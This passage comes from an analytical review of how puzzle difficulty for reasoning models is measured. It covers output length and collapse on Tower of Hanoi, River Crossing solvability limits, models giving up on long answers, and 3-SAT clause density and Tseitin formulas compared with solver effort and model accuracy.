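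Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, tested the effect of output length separately from the number of disks. They kept ten disks and asked for only the first c moves, varying c. The prompt gave a rule for choosing which disk to move at each turn, and the disks were randomly labeled so that models couldn't reproduce a memorized solution. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 all showed a similar collapse in accuracy as c grew. Longer answers were therefore enough to produce the collapse, without extra disks or a strategy to discover.

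Across eight tasks, of which this was one, they found that independent slips fitted the results poorly. They propose instead that small errors in attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens, build up over the text, and that the output goes wrong once their sum crosses a threshold. Because these errors are correlated, their typical size grows in proportion to c. The general formula has two adjustable parameters, a noise rate r and the number of directions q in which an error can push the output. When q = 2 it reduces to

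accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(rc²)).

The table applies both formulas to complete Tower of Hanoi solutions, with the parameters chosen so that accuracy is 50% at seven disks.

| Disks | Moves | Independent slips | Correlated errors (q = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 84% | over 99.9% |
| 6 | 63 | 71% | 94% |
| 7 | 127 | 50% | 50% |
| 8 | 255 | 25% | 16% |
| 9 | 511 | 6% | 4% |

The correlated version stays near 100% for longer and then falls faster, which is closer to what Apple found. The good fit is weaker evidence for the proposed mechanism, because Raju and Netrapalli got comparably good fits by assuming uncorrelated errors that grew more slowly. Neither version explains why a 12-disk attempt should go wrong earlier than a 10-disk one.

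### A comment on the token limit

Soon after the Apple paper appeared, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) argued that the test, not the models, caused the collapse. Anthropic's Claude Opus wrote most of the text. One of the paper's objections, that some River Crossing puzzles had no solution, was correct. Its argument about the Tower of Hanoi changed between versions.

The first version assumed that a model had to rewrite the full list of moves at every step. At ten tokens per move, this would take about 5 × (2ⁿ)² tokens for n disks, or 20,000 at six disks and 82,000 at seven. Models would then reach the 64,000-token limit almost exactly where accuracy began to drop. But readers pointed out that models write the list only once. The first version also stated five tokens per move, while its formulas used ten.

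In the corrected version, Lawsen estimates that a solution for n disks takes about 10 × (2ⁿ − 1) tokens. Twelve disks then need about 41,000 tokens and thirteen need about 82,000, so the token limit rules out only thirteen disks or more. Lawsen acknowledges that the collapse comes well before this and suggests instead that models stop early because they misjudge how much they can write. The evidence cited is a response in which a model broke off its list "to avoid making this too long".

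The comment also describes a test in which Lawsen asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 for a Lua program that would print the solution for 15 disks, instead of the full list of 32,767 moves. Accuracy was "very high" with fewer than 5,000 tokens, although there were too few trials for firm statistics. A recursive program is the same few lines for 5 disks as for 15, so disk count stops being a difficulty parameter when the answer is a program. The test shows that these models know the solution, but not whether they could carry it out move by move.

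Lawsen later called the comment "obvious satire" that readers had mistaken for real research (quoted in Kellogg, 2025), and The Decoder, a news site, describes it as a joke full of errors. The arithmetic can still be checked, and it counts against the comment's original claim.

In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues replied that accuracy starts to collapse at seven and eight disks, far below the token limit. At ten tokens per move, the full move lists for those puzzles take only about 1,300 and 2,600 tokens. They also noted that the first wrong move usually comes early in the list, when many tokens remain, and they removed all results above 12 disks. This convincingly answers the claim that models ran out of tokens, but it is less convincing against the claim that models stopped listing moves before reaching the limit.

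Other replies concerned the conclusions people drew from the results. *beware general claims about generalizable reasoning* notes that many limits reported in earlier work on language models had eased as models grew. Lawrence Chan, quoted in The Decoder, asked why anyone should judge a language model without the code interpreter that chat products provide. Shojaee and colleagues answered that a program would reveal nothing about a model's ability to carry out the steps itself. As with long sums, allowing code changes what the test measures.

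### When models stop early

*Lost in Context* (Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models give up because the answer seems too long, which it calls "context anxiety". Six reasoning models were given 30 problems at each of nine disk counts between 2 and 12, and a language model searched their reasoning for statements that the full answer would be too long to write. By this measure, giving up accounted for 73% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's failures and 66% of DeepSeek-R1's, but only 11% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's and 5% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's. The classification is rough, since on 50 responses also labeled by human annotators, a panel of models missed 20% of the cases of giving up and wrongly flagged 21% of the rest.

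The group states that every problem fitted within the models' output limits, but its own figures contradict this for Claude. In the group's answer format ("Move disk 1 from Peg A to Peg C"), a move takes Claude models about 25 tokens, so 12 disks need about 102,000 tokens. Both Claude models had a limit of 64,000. A statement that the answer would not fit was therefore correct. The other models needed about 13 tokens per move, or about 53,000 for 12 disks. DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking had limits of 60,000, which left them fewer than 7,000 tokens for reasoning.

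The paper's accuracy table also has problems. It gives Claude Sonnet 4.5 a score of 2% at 12 disks, but any correct answer should have been impossible under that limit, and a score out of 30 cannot equal 2%. At eight or ten disks the answer would have fitted easily, even for Claude, so a model that stopped there for lack of room was wrong about the length.

Training a model not to give up raised its accuracy only slightly. Igbinedion and colleagues trained the small open model gpt-oss-20b on reasoning from correct solutions that contained no statements of giving up, using only even numbers of disks, and then tested it on odd numbers. At seven disks, the rate of these statements fell from 63% to 34%, but the number of problems solved rose only from one to two out of 30. At five disks, it rose from 23 to 25. Most of the attempts that no longer ended in giving up seem to have failed anyway,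 which suggests that giving up was not the main obstacle for this model.

### One piece at a time

Another way to avoid a long answer is to ask for it in pieces. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro produce a fixed number of moves per request, starting each time from the position it had reached. They ran ten trials at each size from three to ten disks. Success fell as disks were added, and the model failed consistently from about eight. In a second version, two copies of the model took turns proposing moves to each other. This did worse, with trouble starting at four disks, and the pair often cycled between legal positions without getting closer to the goal.

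Dellibarda Varela and colleagues reasonably conclude that the limit on output length cannot be the whole explanation, because each request needed only a short answer. But the full eight-disk solution still needed 255 correct moves, and splitting it up does not reduce the number of chances for error. Starting from a half-finished position may also be harder than starting from the beginning, because the model has to work out how far the solution has got. Ten trials is also a small sample, since a method with a true success rate of 25% would fail all ten about 6% of the time.

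Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, extended the same idea to 20 disks and completed all 1,048,575 moves without a mistake. They used GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model without reasoning training. Each request contained the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and the model had to give one move and the resulting position. The system repeated each request until one answer led every other by three votes. It discarded any response that was badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, because such responses were more often wrong.

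Voting is effective because independent errors rarely agree. If a single response is right with probability p, and all wrong responses agree with each other (the worst case), the chance that a lead of k votes selects the right one is

pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ).

With p = 0.999 and k = 3, a wrong answer wins about once in a billion steps, so the system would complete all million steps about 99.9% of the time. Without voting, its chance would be practically zero. But the errors were not fully independent. One step took 18 rounds of voting, so some positions were much harder for the model than others.

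Before the full run, Meyerson and colleagues measured the error rate on single steps for puzzles of different sizes and found that adding disks barely changed it. This is the best evidence that disk count has little effect on the difficulty of a single move when the model is given the strategy and the exact position. At one error per thousand moves, a model given this information would solve the eight-disk puzzle 77% of the time, even without voting. Gemini 2.5 Pro's consistent failure at eight disks therefore suggests a much higher error rate per move, perhaps because it had to work out the strategy from the middle of the puzzle.

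The result is weaker evidence of what a model can do alone, because Meyerson and colleagues provided the strategy, and ordinary software stored the position, counted the votes and triggered repeat queries. With this help, a weak model solved the puzzle with 20 disks, while stronger models writing a single answer failed at eight or nine.

### Whether thinking tokens measure difficulty

A second measure of difficulty would be useful because the failure rate depends so much on the test conditions. The number of thinking tokens is an obvious but flawed candidate. A model might be expected to write more when a problem is harder for it, but in Apple's results the count fell on the puzzles that models failed most often.

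Estermann and Wattenhofer (2025), in *Reasoning Effort and Problem Complexity*, found both patterns in Tents, a puzzle in which the solver places tents next to trees on a grid so that no two tents touch and each row and column has the right number. On the puzzles they solved, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini used tokens roughly in proportion to puzzle size, measured as rows times columns. No model solved a puzzle larger than 100 squares. o3-mini's token count peaked around that size and fell on larger puzzles, but the other models' counts showed no such fall. The same count from o3-mini could therefore come from a medium-sized puzzle that it can solve or a large one that it cannot.

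Token counts are also hard to compare between models or settings. DeepSeek-R1 used more tokens than o3-mini on puzzles of the same size, although o3-mini solved larger ones. At high effort, o3-mini used more tokens even on small puzzles that it could solve at a lower setting. Token counts also varied in the Tower of Hanoi study by Igbinedion and colleagues, where correct solutions were about 2,300 tokens longer when the reasoning included a complaint about length, after adjusting for model and disk count.

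Palod, Stechly and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Thinking?*, tested the link between length and difficulty in a setting where they controlled all the training data. They trained a small model from scratch on 500,000 mazes, each with a written record of how A*, a standard search algorithm, solved it. They measured a maze's difficulty by the number of operations A* needed. On new mazes from the same generator, the model wrote longer reasoning for harder mazes. On mazes from a different kind of generator, the relationship disappeared. On 100 grids with no walls, the model found a valid path in only 5, and on some of the easiest it kept writing until it reached its limit of 32,000 tokens.

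Palod and colleagues conclude that the length of the reasoning depends on how closely a problem resembles the training data, not on how much computation it needs. Their model learned by imitating a search algorithm, so this may not apply to large reasoning models, whose training rewards correct answers. But their result shows that a correlation between tokens and difficulty on familiar problems may not hold on unfamiliar ones. Thinking tokens can help rank the puzzles that one model solves at one setting, but they are a poor guide to the difficulty of the puzzles it fails.

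### Controls that separate length from difficulty

The simplest control is to check that the answer fits the token limit, by counting the tokens in a correct solution with each model's own tokenizer and adding room for reasoning. The same 4,095 moves take about 41,000, 53,000 or 102,000 tokens, depending on the format and the model, so a single estimate for all models is not reliable. Testers should count responses that stop early or reach the limit separately from lists with a wrong move.

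Length and disk count can also be varied separately. Raju and Netrapalli changed the number of moves while keeping ten disks. An experiment could do the reverse by putting the strategy in the prompt and asking for the first 31 moves of puzzles with 5, 8 and 12 disks. All three answers would be equally long, so a drop in accuracy would have to come from the extra disks. The closest existing tests, the single-step tests by Meyerson and colleagues, suggest that the drop would be small, but they did not require the model to keep track of earlier moves.

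Some controls require only a closer look at the answers. A tester can check whether the slip rate stays constant, as the simple formula assumes, by recording where the first wrong move occurs. *LEAD* (2026) also requires the model to write the position of the pieces after every move, in both the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping. This distinguishes choosing the wrong move from choosing the right move but recording its result incorrectly. The prompt gives the best strategy for both puzzles, so neither kind of mistake can come from failing to discover it.

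Solution length alone did not explain failure in the Apple study. Models solved more than half of the Tower of Hanoi puzzles that needed about 100 moves but consistently failed River Crossing puzzles that needed only about ten.

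## River Crossing: number of travellers and boat capacity

In River Crossing, one of the four puzzles in the Apple study, n actors and their n agents (the people who represent them in business) must cross a river in a boat that holds k people and cannot cross empty. No actor may be with another actor's agent, on a bank or in the boat, unless the actor's own agent is there too. The Apple group treated the number of actor-agent pairs as the difficulty parameter, but the number of seats matters just as much. Six pairs cannot cross in a boat with three seats but can cross easily in one with four.

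Efimova (2018), in *River Crossing Problems*, traces the puzzle to a collection from about 800 AD. In the traditional version, three couples share a two-seat boat, and no husband will let his wife be with other men unless he is there. This is the same as the actors' rule, with different names. The better-known missionaries and cannibals puzzle appeared in the late 1870s and requires that cannibals never outnumber missionaries where any missionaries are present. Efimova proved that a solution to either puzzle can be converted into a solution to the other, so both have the same limits.

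### How many pairs can cross

With a two-seat boat, at most three pairs can cross, and with a three-seat boat, at most five. Efimova proved these limits, and *Variations on the Missionaries and Cannibals Problem* (Spahn and Zeilberger, 2022) gives the same ones.

The limits come from what happens once there are agents on both banks. Every actor must then be on the same bank as their own agent, so each bank holds only complete pairs. With two or three seats, the boat can carry just one pair from such a position to another one like it, and if a pair then brings the boat back, nothing has changed. To make progress, all the agents still on the near bank have to cross in one trip. At most k pairs can be on the far bank by then, and one of them has to return with the boat, which leaves at least n − (k − 1) agents on the near bank. They fit into k seats only if

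n ≤ 2k − 1,

which is three pairs for k = 2 and five for k = 3.

A fourth seat removes the limit on the number of pairs. Two pairs cross and one pair returns, so each round trip leaves one more pair on the far side. Actors always travel with their own agents, so the safety rule is never broken. With n pairs, two are left after n − 2 round trips, and they cross together, for a total of 2(n − 2) + 1, or 2n − 3, crossings. Spahn and Zeilberger show that no shorter solution exists for seven or more pairs. For 100 pairs, the solution takes 197 crossings, compared with 255 moves for the Tower of Hanoi with eight disks.

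| Pairs | Seats | Crossings in the shortest solution |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 5 |
| 3 | 2 | 11 |
| 4 | 3 | 9 |
| 5 | 3 | 11 |
| 6 | 3 | no solution |
| 6 | 4 | 9 |
| 100 | 4 | 197 |

The Apple group used a two-seat boat for two or three pairs of travellers and a three-seat boat for more. Going from three pairs to four therefore also added a seat, and the shortest solution for four pairs takes two fewer crossings than the one for three.

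### Claude's failure with three pairs

Shojaee and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking was nearly perfect on the 31-move Tower of Hanoi but failed River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11 crossings, and made its first mistake as early as the fourth. They argue that the amount of searching required can't explain this, because an 11-crossing puzzle has far fewer possible solutions to search through than the eight-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 255 moves. They suggest instead that River Crossing puzzles with larger numbers of pairs are scarce on the web, so models may have seen few of them in training.

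Lawsen points out that choosing each move in the Tower of Hanoi takes almost no work, so comparing search spaces is less informative than it seems. In River Crossing, several crossings are usually legal, and the right one can look like a step backwards. In every shortest solution for three pairs, the sixth crossing takes a complete pair back to the side they started from.

A scarcity of examples also poorly explains the failure at three pairs and two seats. This is the classic size of the puzzle, and writers on AI have used it as an example since the 1960s. If scarcity was the problem, it was probably a scarcity of examples worded with actors and agents rather than of puzzles this size.

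Shojaee and colleagues published a sample of Claude's reasoning on the two-pair puzzle, which suggests that Claude had trouble applying the rule itself. Claude considered sending one pair across and bringing the agent back, which is a correct start, but rejected it because an actor would be with the wrong agent. It overlooked that the actor's own agent was there too. Later it made the same start and then sent the second pair across, without noticing that this illegally left the first actor with the second agent and without their own. The prompt already contained a full solution for two pairs, as an example of the answer format. One sample cannot show how common such mistakes were, but a model that misjudges which positions are legal will struggle with puzzles of any size.

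Several experiments could test the scarcity explanation. The most direct would be to give a model the same puzzle worded with couples, with actors and agents, and with invented roles. The positions and legal crossings would be identical, so any difference in accuracy would come from the wording. The model might still succeed with couples because it had memorized the published solution, so the test should also include puzzles that start partway through, from positions outside that solution. For an open model with public training data, researchers could count how often each combination of pairs and seats occurs in the data and compare the counts with accuracy. They could also ask the model whether individual positions are legal. If it were often wrong, the rule would be at least part of the problem, whatever the model had seen in training.

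### Scoring models on impossible puzzles

The first version of the Apple paper, from June 2025, also included puzzles with six or more pairs and three seats. These have no solution, so every answer scored zero. Lawsen pointed this out in a comment within days. In the revised version, Shojaee and colleagues kept only puzzles with fewer than six pairs, all of which can be solved. They explain that the puzzle's dynamics "shift considerably" at six pairs, where four seats are needed. This understates the original error of scoring models on impossible tasks. But they are right that the correction does not change their main result, because accuracy had mostly collapsed by three pairs.

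The error arose because the group increased n while leaving k at 3. A simulator that only checks proposed solutions rejects every answer to an impossible puzzle, so the scores look the same as for a puzzle that is merely too hard. By the definition used here, model difficulty is 100% for every model, including one that reasons perfectly. Lawsen also writes that models scored zero for correctly recognizing that the puzzles were unsolvable, but the comment includes no responses in which a model recognized this.

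A generator can avoid unsolvable puzzles by solving each one before using it, which takes little computation for small numbers of pairs. For four missionaries, four cannibals and a two-seat boat, Efimova counts 26 legal positions. Only 11 of them can be reached from the start, and the finish is not among them. Spahn and Zeilberger's program found all four shortest solutions to the puzzle with three missionaries and three cannibals in 0.04 seconds.

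Impossible puzzles can also be useful if the stored answer is "impossible". *LLM+AL* (2025) draws on a list of variations on the missionaries and cannibals puzzle that the AI pioneer John McCarthy published in 1998. One variation has four missionaries, four cannibals and the original two-seat boat, so the correct answer is that they cannot cross.

### A hundred pairs are easier than five

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated the River Crossing experiment with Gemini 2.5 Pro, using only puzzles that have a solution. They kept Apple's prompts almost unchanged, varied the boat from two to four seats and the number of pairs from 2 to 100, and ran each combination ten times. (Their abstract mentions "over 100 agent pairs", but 100 was the largest number they tested.)

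Gemini had little trouble with two or four seats, and it reliably solved the puzzle with 100 pairs. It did worst with three seats and four or five pairs, especially five, and it also used the most tokens on those puzzles. Accuracy therefore doesn't consistently fall as the number of pairs rises if the number of seats changes too. The number of crossings can't explain the pattern either, because five pairs with three seats and three pairs with two seats both take 11 crossings, but only the five-pair puzzle gave Gemini much trouble.

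Gemini's success with three pairs also shows that not all reasoning models of the time failed there as Claude did. The comparison does not settle the scarcity question, because the two models had different training data.

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues say the five-pair puzzle is hard because it is at the edge of what is solvable, where few solutions exist and each requires precise planning. But three pairs with two seats is also at the edge, since n = 2k − 1 in both cases, and it has fewer solutions. In the missionaries version, Spahn and Zeilberger count 4 shortest solutions for three pairs with two seats, 25 for five pairs with three seats, and, with four seats, 361 for any number of pairs from seven up. If few solutions made a puzzle hard, the three-pair puzzle should have been the hardest. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues also say that puzzles with more than five pairs and three seats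 have a broader range of solutions, although by their own criterion these puzzles have none.

The puzzles that were easy for Gemini may have been easy for different reasons. The three-pair puzzle is famous, so Gemini may have learned its solution. With four seats, a solver can repeat the same two crossings until everyone is across, without separating a pair. Puzzles with four or five pairs and three seats are less familiar, and the solver has to separate actors from their agents and reunite them in the right order. These differences would explain the results, but nobody seems to have tested that directly.

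### Small models trained on the puzzle

Researchers can only guess how many River Crossing puzzles were in the training data of large commercial models. In *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models*, Mannem, Mahjabin and colleagues (2026) controlled this number by training two small models themselves. Their benchmark, RecurrReason, contains the same four puzzles as the Apple study, at sizes 1 to 10, and a computer search found the shortest solutions. For River Crossing, size is the number of pairs, and the search also confirmed which boats were large enough.

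The models were T5-small, with 60 million parameters (the numbers a model learns), and GPT-2, with 124 million. They learned from puzzles of sizes 1 to 7 to predict the next position from the current one and the goal. In the test, each model had to continue from its own predictions until it reached the goal, and a single illegal move counted as failure. The table gives the best result for each puzzle.

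| Puzzle | New puzzles, sizes 1 to 7 | Sizes 8 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks World | 97.27% | 81% |
| Tower of Hanoi | 11.11% | 0% |
| Checker Jumping | 1.11% | 0.10% |
| River Crossing | 0% | 0% |

T5-small had already been trained on ordinary text before it achieved the Blocks World scores. Its Blocks World accuracy was 84% at sizes 8 and 9 and 75% at size 10, so it had learned something that carried over to larger puzzles. GPT-2 solved at most 25% of the Blocks World puzzles at the trained sizes and none of the larger ones. The Tower of Hanoi score comes from one solved puzzle out of nine, and that puzzle had a single disk. The few Checker Jumping puzzles that were solved started in the goal position.

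Neither a shortage of examples nor longer solutions can explain the gap between River Crossing and Blocks World here. At sizes 1 to 7, the benchmark has 630 River Crossing puzzles and 549 Blocks World puzzles, and the River Crossing solutions average about 3.5 crossings, compared with 5.9 moves in Blocks World. The River Crossing solutions are so short partly because many of the puzzles start with some pairs already across.

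Mannem and colleagues argue that the difference comes from how much a model has to check before each move. In Blocks World, it only has to look at the top of a stack to know whether a block can move, while in River Crossing it has to check everyone on both banks and in the boat. River Crossing also has many more moves to consider. With five pairs on one bank and three seats, there are 175 ways to fill the boat (10 with one person, 45 with two and 120 with three), most of them illegal.

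This explanation is plausible, but the four puzzles differ in too many ways for the experiment to isolate it. A better test would keep the travellers and the boat the same and change only the safety rule, for example by applying it to the boat but not to the banks.

The results also apply only loosely to Claude and Gemini, which are far larger and are given the rules in words, whereas T5-small and GPT-2 had to infer them from examples. T5-small and GPT-2 also scored zero on River Crossing at every puzzle size, so their results cannot show whether adding pairs makes the puzzle harder.

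## Boolean satisfiability: clause density and solver effort

River Crossing becomes impossible when there are too many pairs for the boat. Boolean satisfiability problems similarly become impossible when there are too many constraints for the number of variables, and solvers need the most computation near that boundary. The amount of computation measures difficulty independently of people and language models, so researchers can check whether models fail on the same problems that take solvers the most computation.

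### Variables, clauses and density

A Boolean variable is either true or false. A clause is a short list of variables, some of which may be negated, and it holds if at least one entry is true. For example, the clause "a or not b or c" fails only when a is false, b is true and c is false. A formula is a collection of clauses. It is satisfiable if some assignment of values to the variables satisfies every clause, and unsatisfiable otherwise. In 3-SAT, the most studied version, every clause has three entries. 3-SAT is NP-complete, which means that a fast general method for it would also solve many planning, packing and scheduling problems.

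A generator of random 3-SAT formulas has two settings, the number of variables n and the number of clauses m. For each clause it draws three different variables and negates each one with a probability of one half. The clause density is m/n. Since every clause rules out one assignment in eight, the average number of satisfying assignments is

2ⁿ × (7/8)ᵐ.

Ten variables have 1,024 possible assignments. On average, about 71 of them satisfy a formula with 20 clauses, about 3 satisfy one with 43 clauses, and 0.02 satisfy one with 80. Sparse formulas therefore nearly always have a solution and dense ones nearly never do. When there are many variables, the change is abrupt and happens at a density of about 4.26. (The average itself only falls below one at a density of 5.19, because a few formulas with very many solutions pull it up.)

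### What a solver conflict counts

A modern solver picks a variable, tries a value for it and works through the consequences. If all but one of the entries in a clause are already false, the last one must be true, which may settle another variable, and so on. Sometimes this forces a variable to be both true and false, which is called a conflict. The solver then identifies which of its choices caused the conflict, adds a clause that forbids that combination, and backtracks. The number of conflicts before the solver finishes is a common measure of how hard the formula was for it. Researchers have used the same count for zebra puzzles, the logic puzzles about who lives in which house.

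In a sparse formula, most of the solver's choices can still lead to a solution. In a dense one, a contradiction appears after only a few choices, so the solver can quickly rule out large groups of assignments. Near the threshold, solutions are rare but contradictions appear only after many choices, so the solver has to search much more. Zhang, Chen and Chen (2026), in *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs*, reproduced this easy-hard-easy pattern with the solver MiniSat on formulas with 75 variables. MiniSat's median number of choices was highest near a density of 4.26. Raising density from 3 to 4.26 therefore makes formulas harder for a solver, and raising it further makes them easier again.

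### Language models across the threshold

Hazra, Venturato and colleagues (2025) tested whether models follow the same pattern in *Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?* They turned about 5,000 random formulas into questions about ordering food. Each dish stood for a variable and each guest for a clause. A guest was satisfied if the order included a dish they liked or left out one they disliked. The models had to give an order that satisfied every guest or report that none existed. The formulas had at most 10 variables and densities from 1 to 11.

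GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 did well on sparse and dense formulas, but their accuracy fell to about 10% near the threshold. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 also did worse there, but it was still more accurate near the threshold than the other models were on easy formulas. Hazra and colleagues conclude that most models rely on statistical cues, which are of little use near the threshold, while R1 shows signs of having learned to search.

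The dip need not have the same cause as the solver's peak, even though the two look alike. Below the threshold, a rough guess with a few corrections will often work, and well above it the answer "no solution" is almost always right. Neither shortcut works in between. Two further results support this explanation. When a formula had a solution, the models other than R1 did better if a larger share of all assignments satisfied it, as they would if they were guessing. Hazra and colleagues report that these models also had a dip in 2-SAT, where clauses have two entries and the threshold is at a density of 1. A simple method solves every 2-SAT formula quickly, so a dip there is hard to attribute to a need for exhaustive search.

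R1's written reasoning resembles a search, with trial assignments and backtracking from dead ends. R1 sometimes stopped before trying every branch and sometimes made bookkeeping errors, such as checking only 47 of 48 clauses. These errors become more likely as the number of clauses grows, regardless of clause density.

### When the usual answer changes with density

Changing the density also changes which answer is usually correct, and this alone can produce a dramatic accuracy curve. Suppose that a model ignores the formula and answers "satisfiable" with probability q. If a share s of the formulas at some density is satisfiable, its accuracy is

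s × q + (1 − s) × (1 − q).

With q = 0.95, accuracy is 95% where every formula is satisfiable and 5% where none is. Accuracy would fall steeply at the threshold, as if the model had reached the limit of its reasoning.

Zhang and colleagues found something similar. They gave 12 models random formulas with 75 variables, 320 at each of five densities from 3.5 to 5.5. At 3.5, most models were right nearly every time. At 5.0 and above, most were wrong nearly every time because they kept answering "satisfiable". GPT-5 and o1 were the clear exceptions. Unlike in the food-ordering test, accuracy did not recover at high densities, although dense formulas are easier for a solver. The models' default answers largely determine the shape of both accuracy curves. It isn't clear why those defaults differed between the two studies, which used different models and prompts and very different numbers of variables.

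The same bias affects benchmarks that use other settings. *SATBench* (Wei et al., 2025) sets the difficulty of its 2,100 word puzzles by the number of clauses. The strongest model tested, OpenAI's o4-mini, answered 65.0% of the hard unsatisfiable puzzles correctly, compared with 50% for random guessing. A tendency to answer "satisfiable" was among the main errors.

To remove the distortion, Zhang and colleagues built matched pairs. They took unsatisfiable formulas with densities from 3.5 to 4.0 and made each one satisfiable with a single edit, such as negating one entry or deleting one clause. A model got credit only if it judged both formulas in a pair correctly. A model that always answers "satisfiable" judges half the formulas correctly but gets no credit, and one that randomly answers "satisfiable" with probability q gets credit for an expected q(1 − q) of the pairs, which is at most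 25%.

With five or ten variables, the models judged nearly all pairs correctly. At 25 variables, GPT-5 got 79% of them, but models without reasoning training typically got less than 20%, even though their ordinary accuracy was about 50%. At 50 variables, GPT-5 got 35%, but this figure is rough because only about a fifth of its runs finished in time. At nearly constant density, the number of variables therefore ranks these problems well by difficulty. The comparison is imperfect because unsatisfiable formulas below the threshold become rarer as the number of variables grows, so the larger ones in the test are more unusual for their size.

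### Contradictions hidden in a graph

In random formulas, density and solver effort change together. A tester can separate them using Tseitin formulas, which can have the same density but take a solver very different amounts of work.

The smallest useful example is a triangle whose sides are the variables a, b and c. At each corner, exactly one of the two sides that meet there must be true, so the numbers of true sides at the three corners must add up to 3. But each true side is counted at two corners, so the total must be even, and no assignment can satisfy all three constraints. The constraint "exactly one of a and b" becomes two clauses, "a or b" and "not a or not b", so the triangle gives six clauses on three variables.

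The general version uses any graph, a set of points with lines between some of them. Every line is a variable, and every point has a charge of 0 or 1 that sets whether the number of true lines at that point must be even or odd. *The Power of Small Symmetries* (2026) explains that a point with d lines needs 2^(d−1) clauses, one for each combination of values the rule forbids. If the graph is connected, the formula is satisfiable exactly when the charges add up to an even number. *On the Expressive Power of GNNs for Boolean Satisfiability* (2026) uses this fact to show that satisfiability here is a property of the whole graph. An unsatisfiable formula need not contain a contradiction in any small part.

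Solvers of the kind described above can prove such a contradiction only by resolution. Resolution takes one clause containing x and another containing "not x" and joins their remaining parts into a new clause. From "a or b" and "not b or not c" it derives "a or not c", which together with "a or c" gives a. Two similar steps give "not a", and a fifth step combines a with "not a" to complete the contradiction for the triangle.

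Proof length depends on the graph. When a solver combines the rules for a group of points, the lines inside the group cancel out, and the result is an even-or-odd rule for the k lines that leave the group. Writing that rule takes 2^(k−1) clauses. On a ladder (two long rails joined by rungs), a solver can work from one end to the other with only a few lines leaving the group at any time. In an expander, a graph so well connected that every large group has many lines leaving it, k grows with the size of the graph. Resolution proofs therefore grow exponentially with size on expanders but only moderately on ladders.

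This difficulty comes from resolution rather than the problem itself. Anyone who recognizes a Tseitin formula can recover the charges and add them up to determine whether it is satisfiable, which takes about as long for an expander graph as for a ladder graph.

### Solver effort against model accuracy

Verma (2026), in *Solver-Hard Is Not Model-Hard*, used this contrast to test whether formulas that are hard for a solver are also hard for language models. The expanders were random graphs with three lines at every point, which gives a density of about 2.67. The ladders had nearly the same density and no clause longer than three entries. All of these formulas were unsatisfiable. Verma first ran them through the solver Glucose, along with random unsatisfiable formulas at a density of about 6. The table gives the median number of conflicts. (The ladders had two variables fewer than each column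 states.)

| Family | 12 variables | 24 variables | 36 variables | 60 variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expander | 28.5 | 113 | 550 | 5,550 |
| Ladder | 8 | 33 | 59 | 117 |
| Random, density 6 | 6.5 | 11 | 16.5 | 43.5 |

At 60 variables, expanders caused 51 times as many conflicts as ladders on average. The difference was in the same direction for five other solvers, and their smallest ratio at 36 or more variables was 7.

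Three models then classified each of 243 formulas as satisfiable or unsatisfiable, without being asked for a solution or a proof. The models were Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 4 Maverick from Meta, and Mistral Large 3. The set contained 60 formulas from each of four families and three pigeonhole formulas, which state that n + 1 pigeons fit into n holes with no two sharing. A person can easily see that pigeonhole formulas are unsatisfiable, but they have no short resolution proof because resolution has no compact way to count, as *Generalizing Boolean Satisfiability I* (2011) explains. The table shows how often each model was right, counting answers without a clear verdict as wrong.

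| Family | Satisfiable | Llama 3.3 | Llama 4 | Mistral Large 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, density 3 | yes | 92% | 100% | 38% |
| Random, density 6 | no | 27% | 0% | 2% |
| Ladder | no | 38% | 22% | 47% |
| Expander | no | 18% | 53% | 30% |
| Pigeonhole (3 formulas) | no | 100% | 33% | 100% |

If formulas that take a solver more effort were also harder for models, models should do better on ladders than on expanders. Llama 3.3 did, by 20 percentage points, and so did Mistral Large 3, by 17, though the second gap could be chance (p = 0.06). Llama 4 did worse on ladders, by 32 points before rounding. Pooled over the three models, accuracy was 1.7 points higher on ladders, a gap that could easily be chance (p = 0.74). Across all the unsatisfiable formulas, models were slightly more likely to be right when the solver had met more conflicts (correlation +0.15). The random formulas at density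 6 caused the fewest conflicts of any unsatisfiable family, yet the models did worst or nearly worst on them.

Solver conflicts clearly fail to predict these verdicts, but the verdicts may not measure difficulty. Llama 4 was right on every satisfiable random formula and wrong on every unsatisfiable one, so it evidently answered "satisfiable" to all of them. No model scored above 53% on any of the large unsatisfiable families, which is little better than a coin flip. Every ladder and expander formula has the same correct answer, so the gaps may only show which kind of formula makes a model more likely to answer "unsatisfiable", not which kind is harder to solve.

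Verma acknowledges that the formulas' sizes are another limitation. The models were given formulas with 12 to 30 variables, because they were rarely right at larger sizes. From 12 to 24 variables, expanders caused only about 3.5 times as many conflicts as ladders. The 51-fold gap therefore occurs at a size where nobody compared the models' accuracy. The two families are also less closely matched at small sizes. In Verma's construction, an expander with 12 variables has 32 clauses, while its partner ladder has 10 variables and 24 clauses, eight of which have only two entries.

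The accuracy results also cover only three models. A fourth, gpt-oss-120b, gave no usable verdict on 189 of the 243 formulas, and Verma excluded it under a rule for such cases. Including it would have changed the pooled gap only to 2.5 points. But it was the only reasoning model, so the accuracy results include no model that searches at length before answering. Verma kept Mistral Large 3, although it gave no verdict on 29% of the formulas.

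### Relabelled pigeons and token counts

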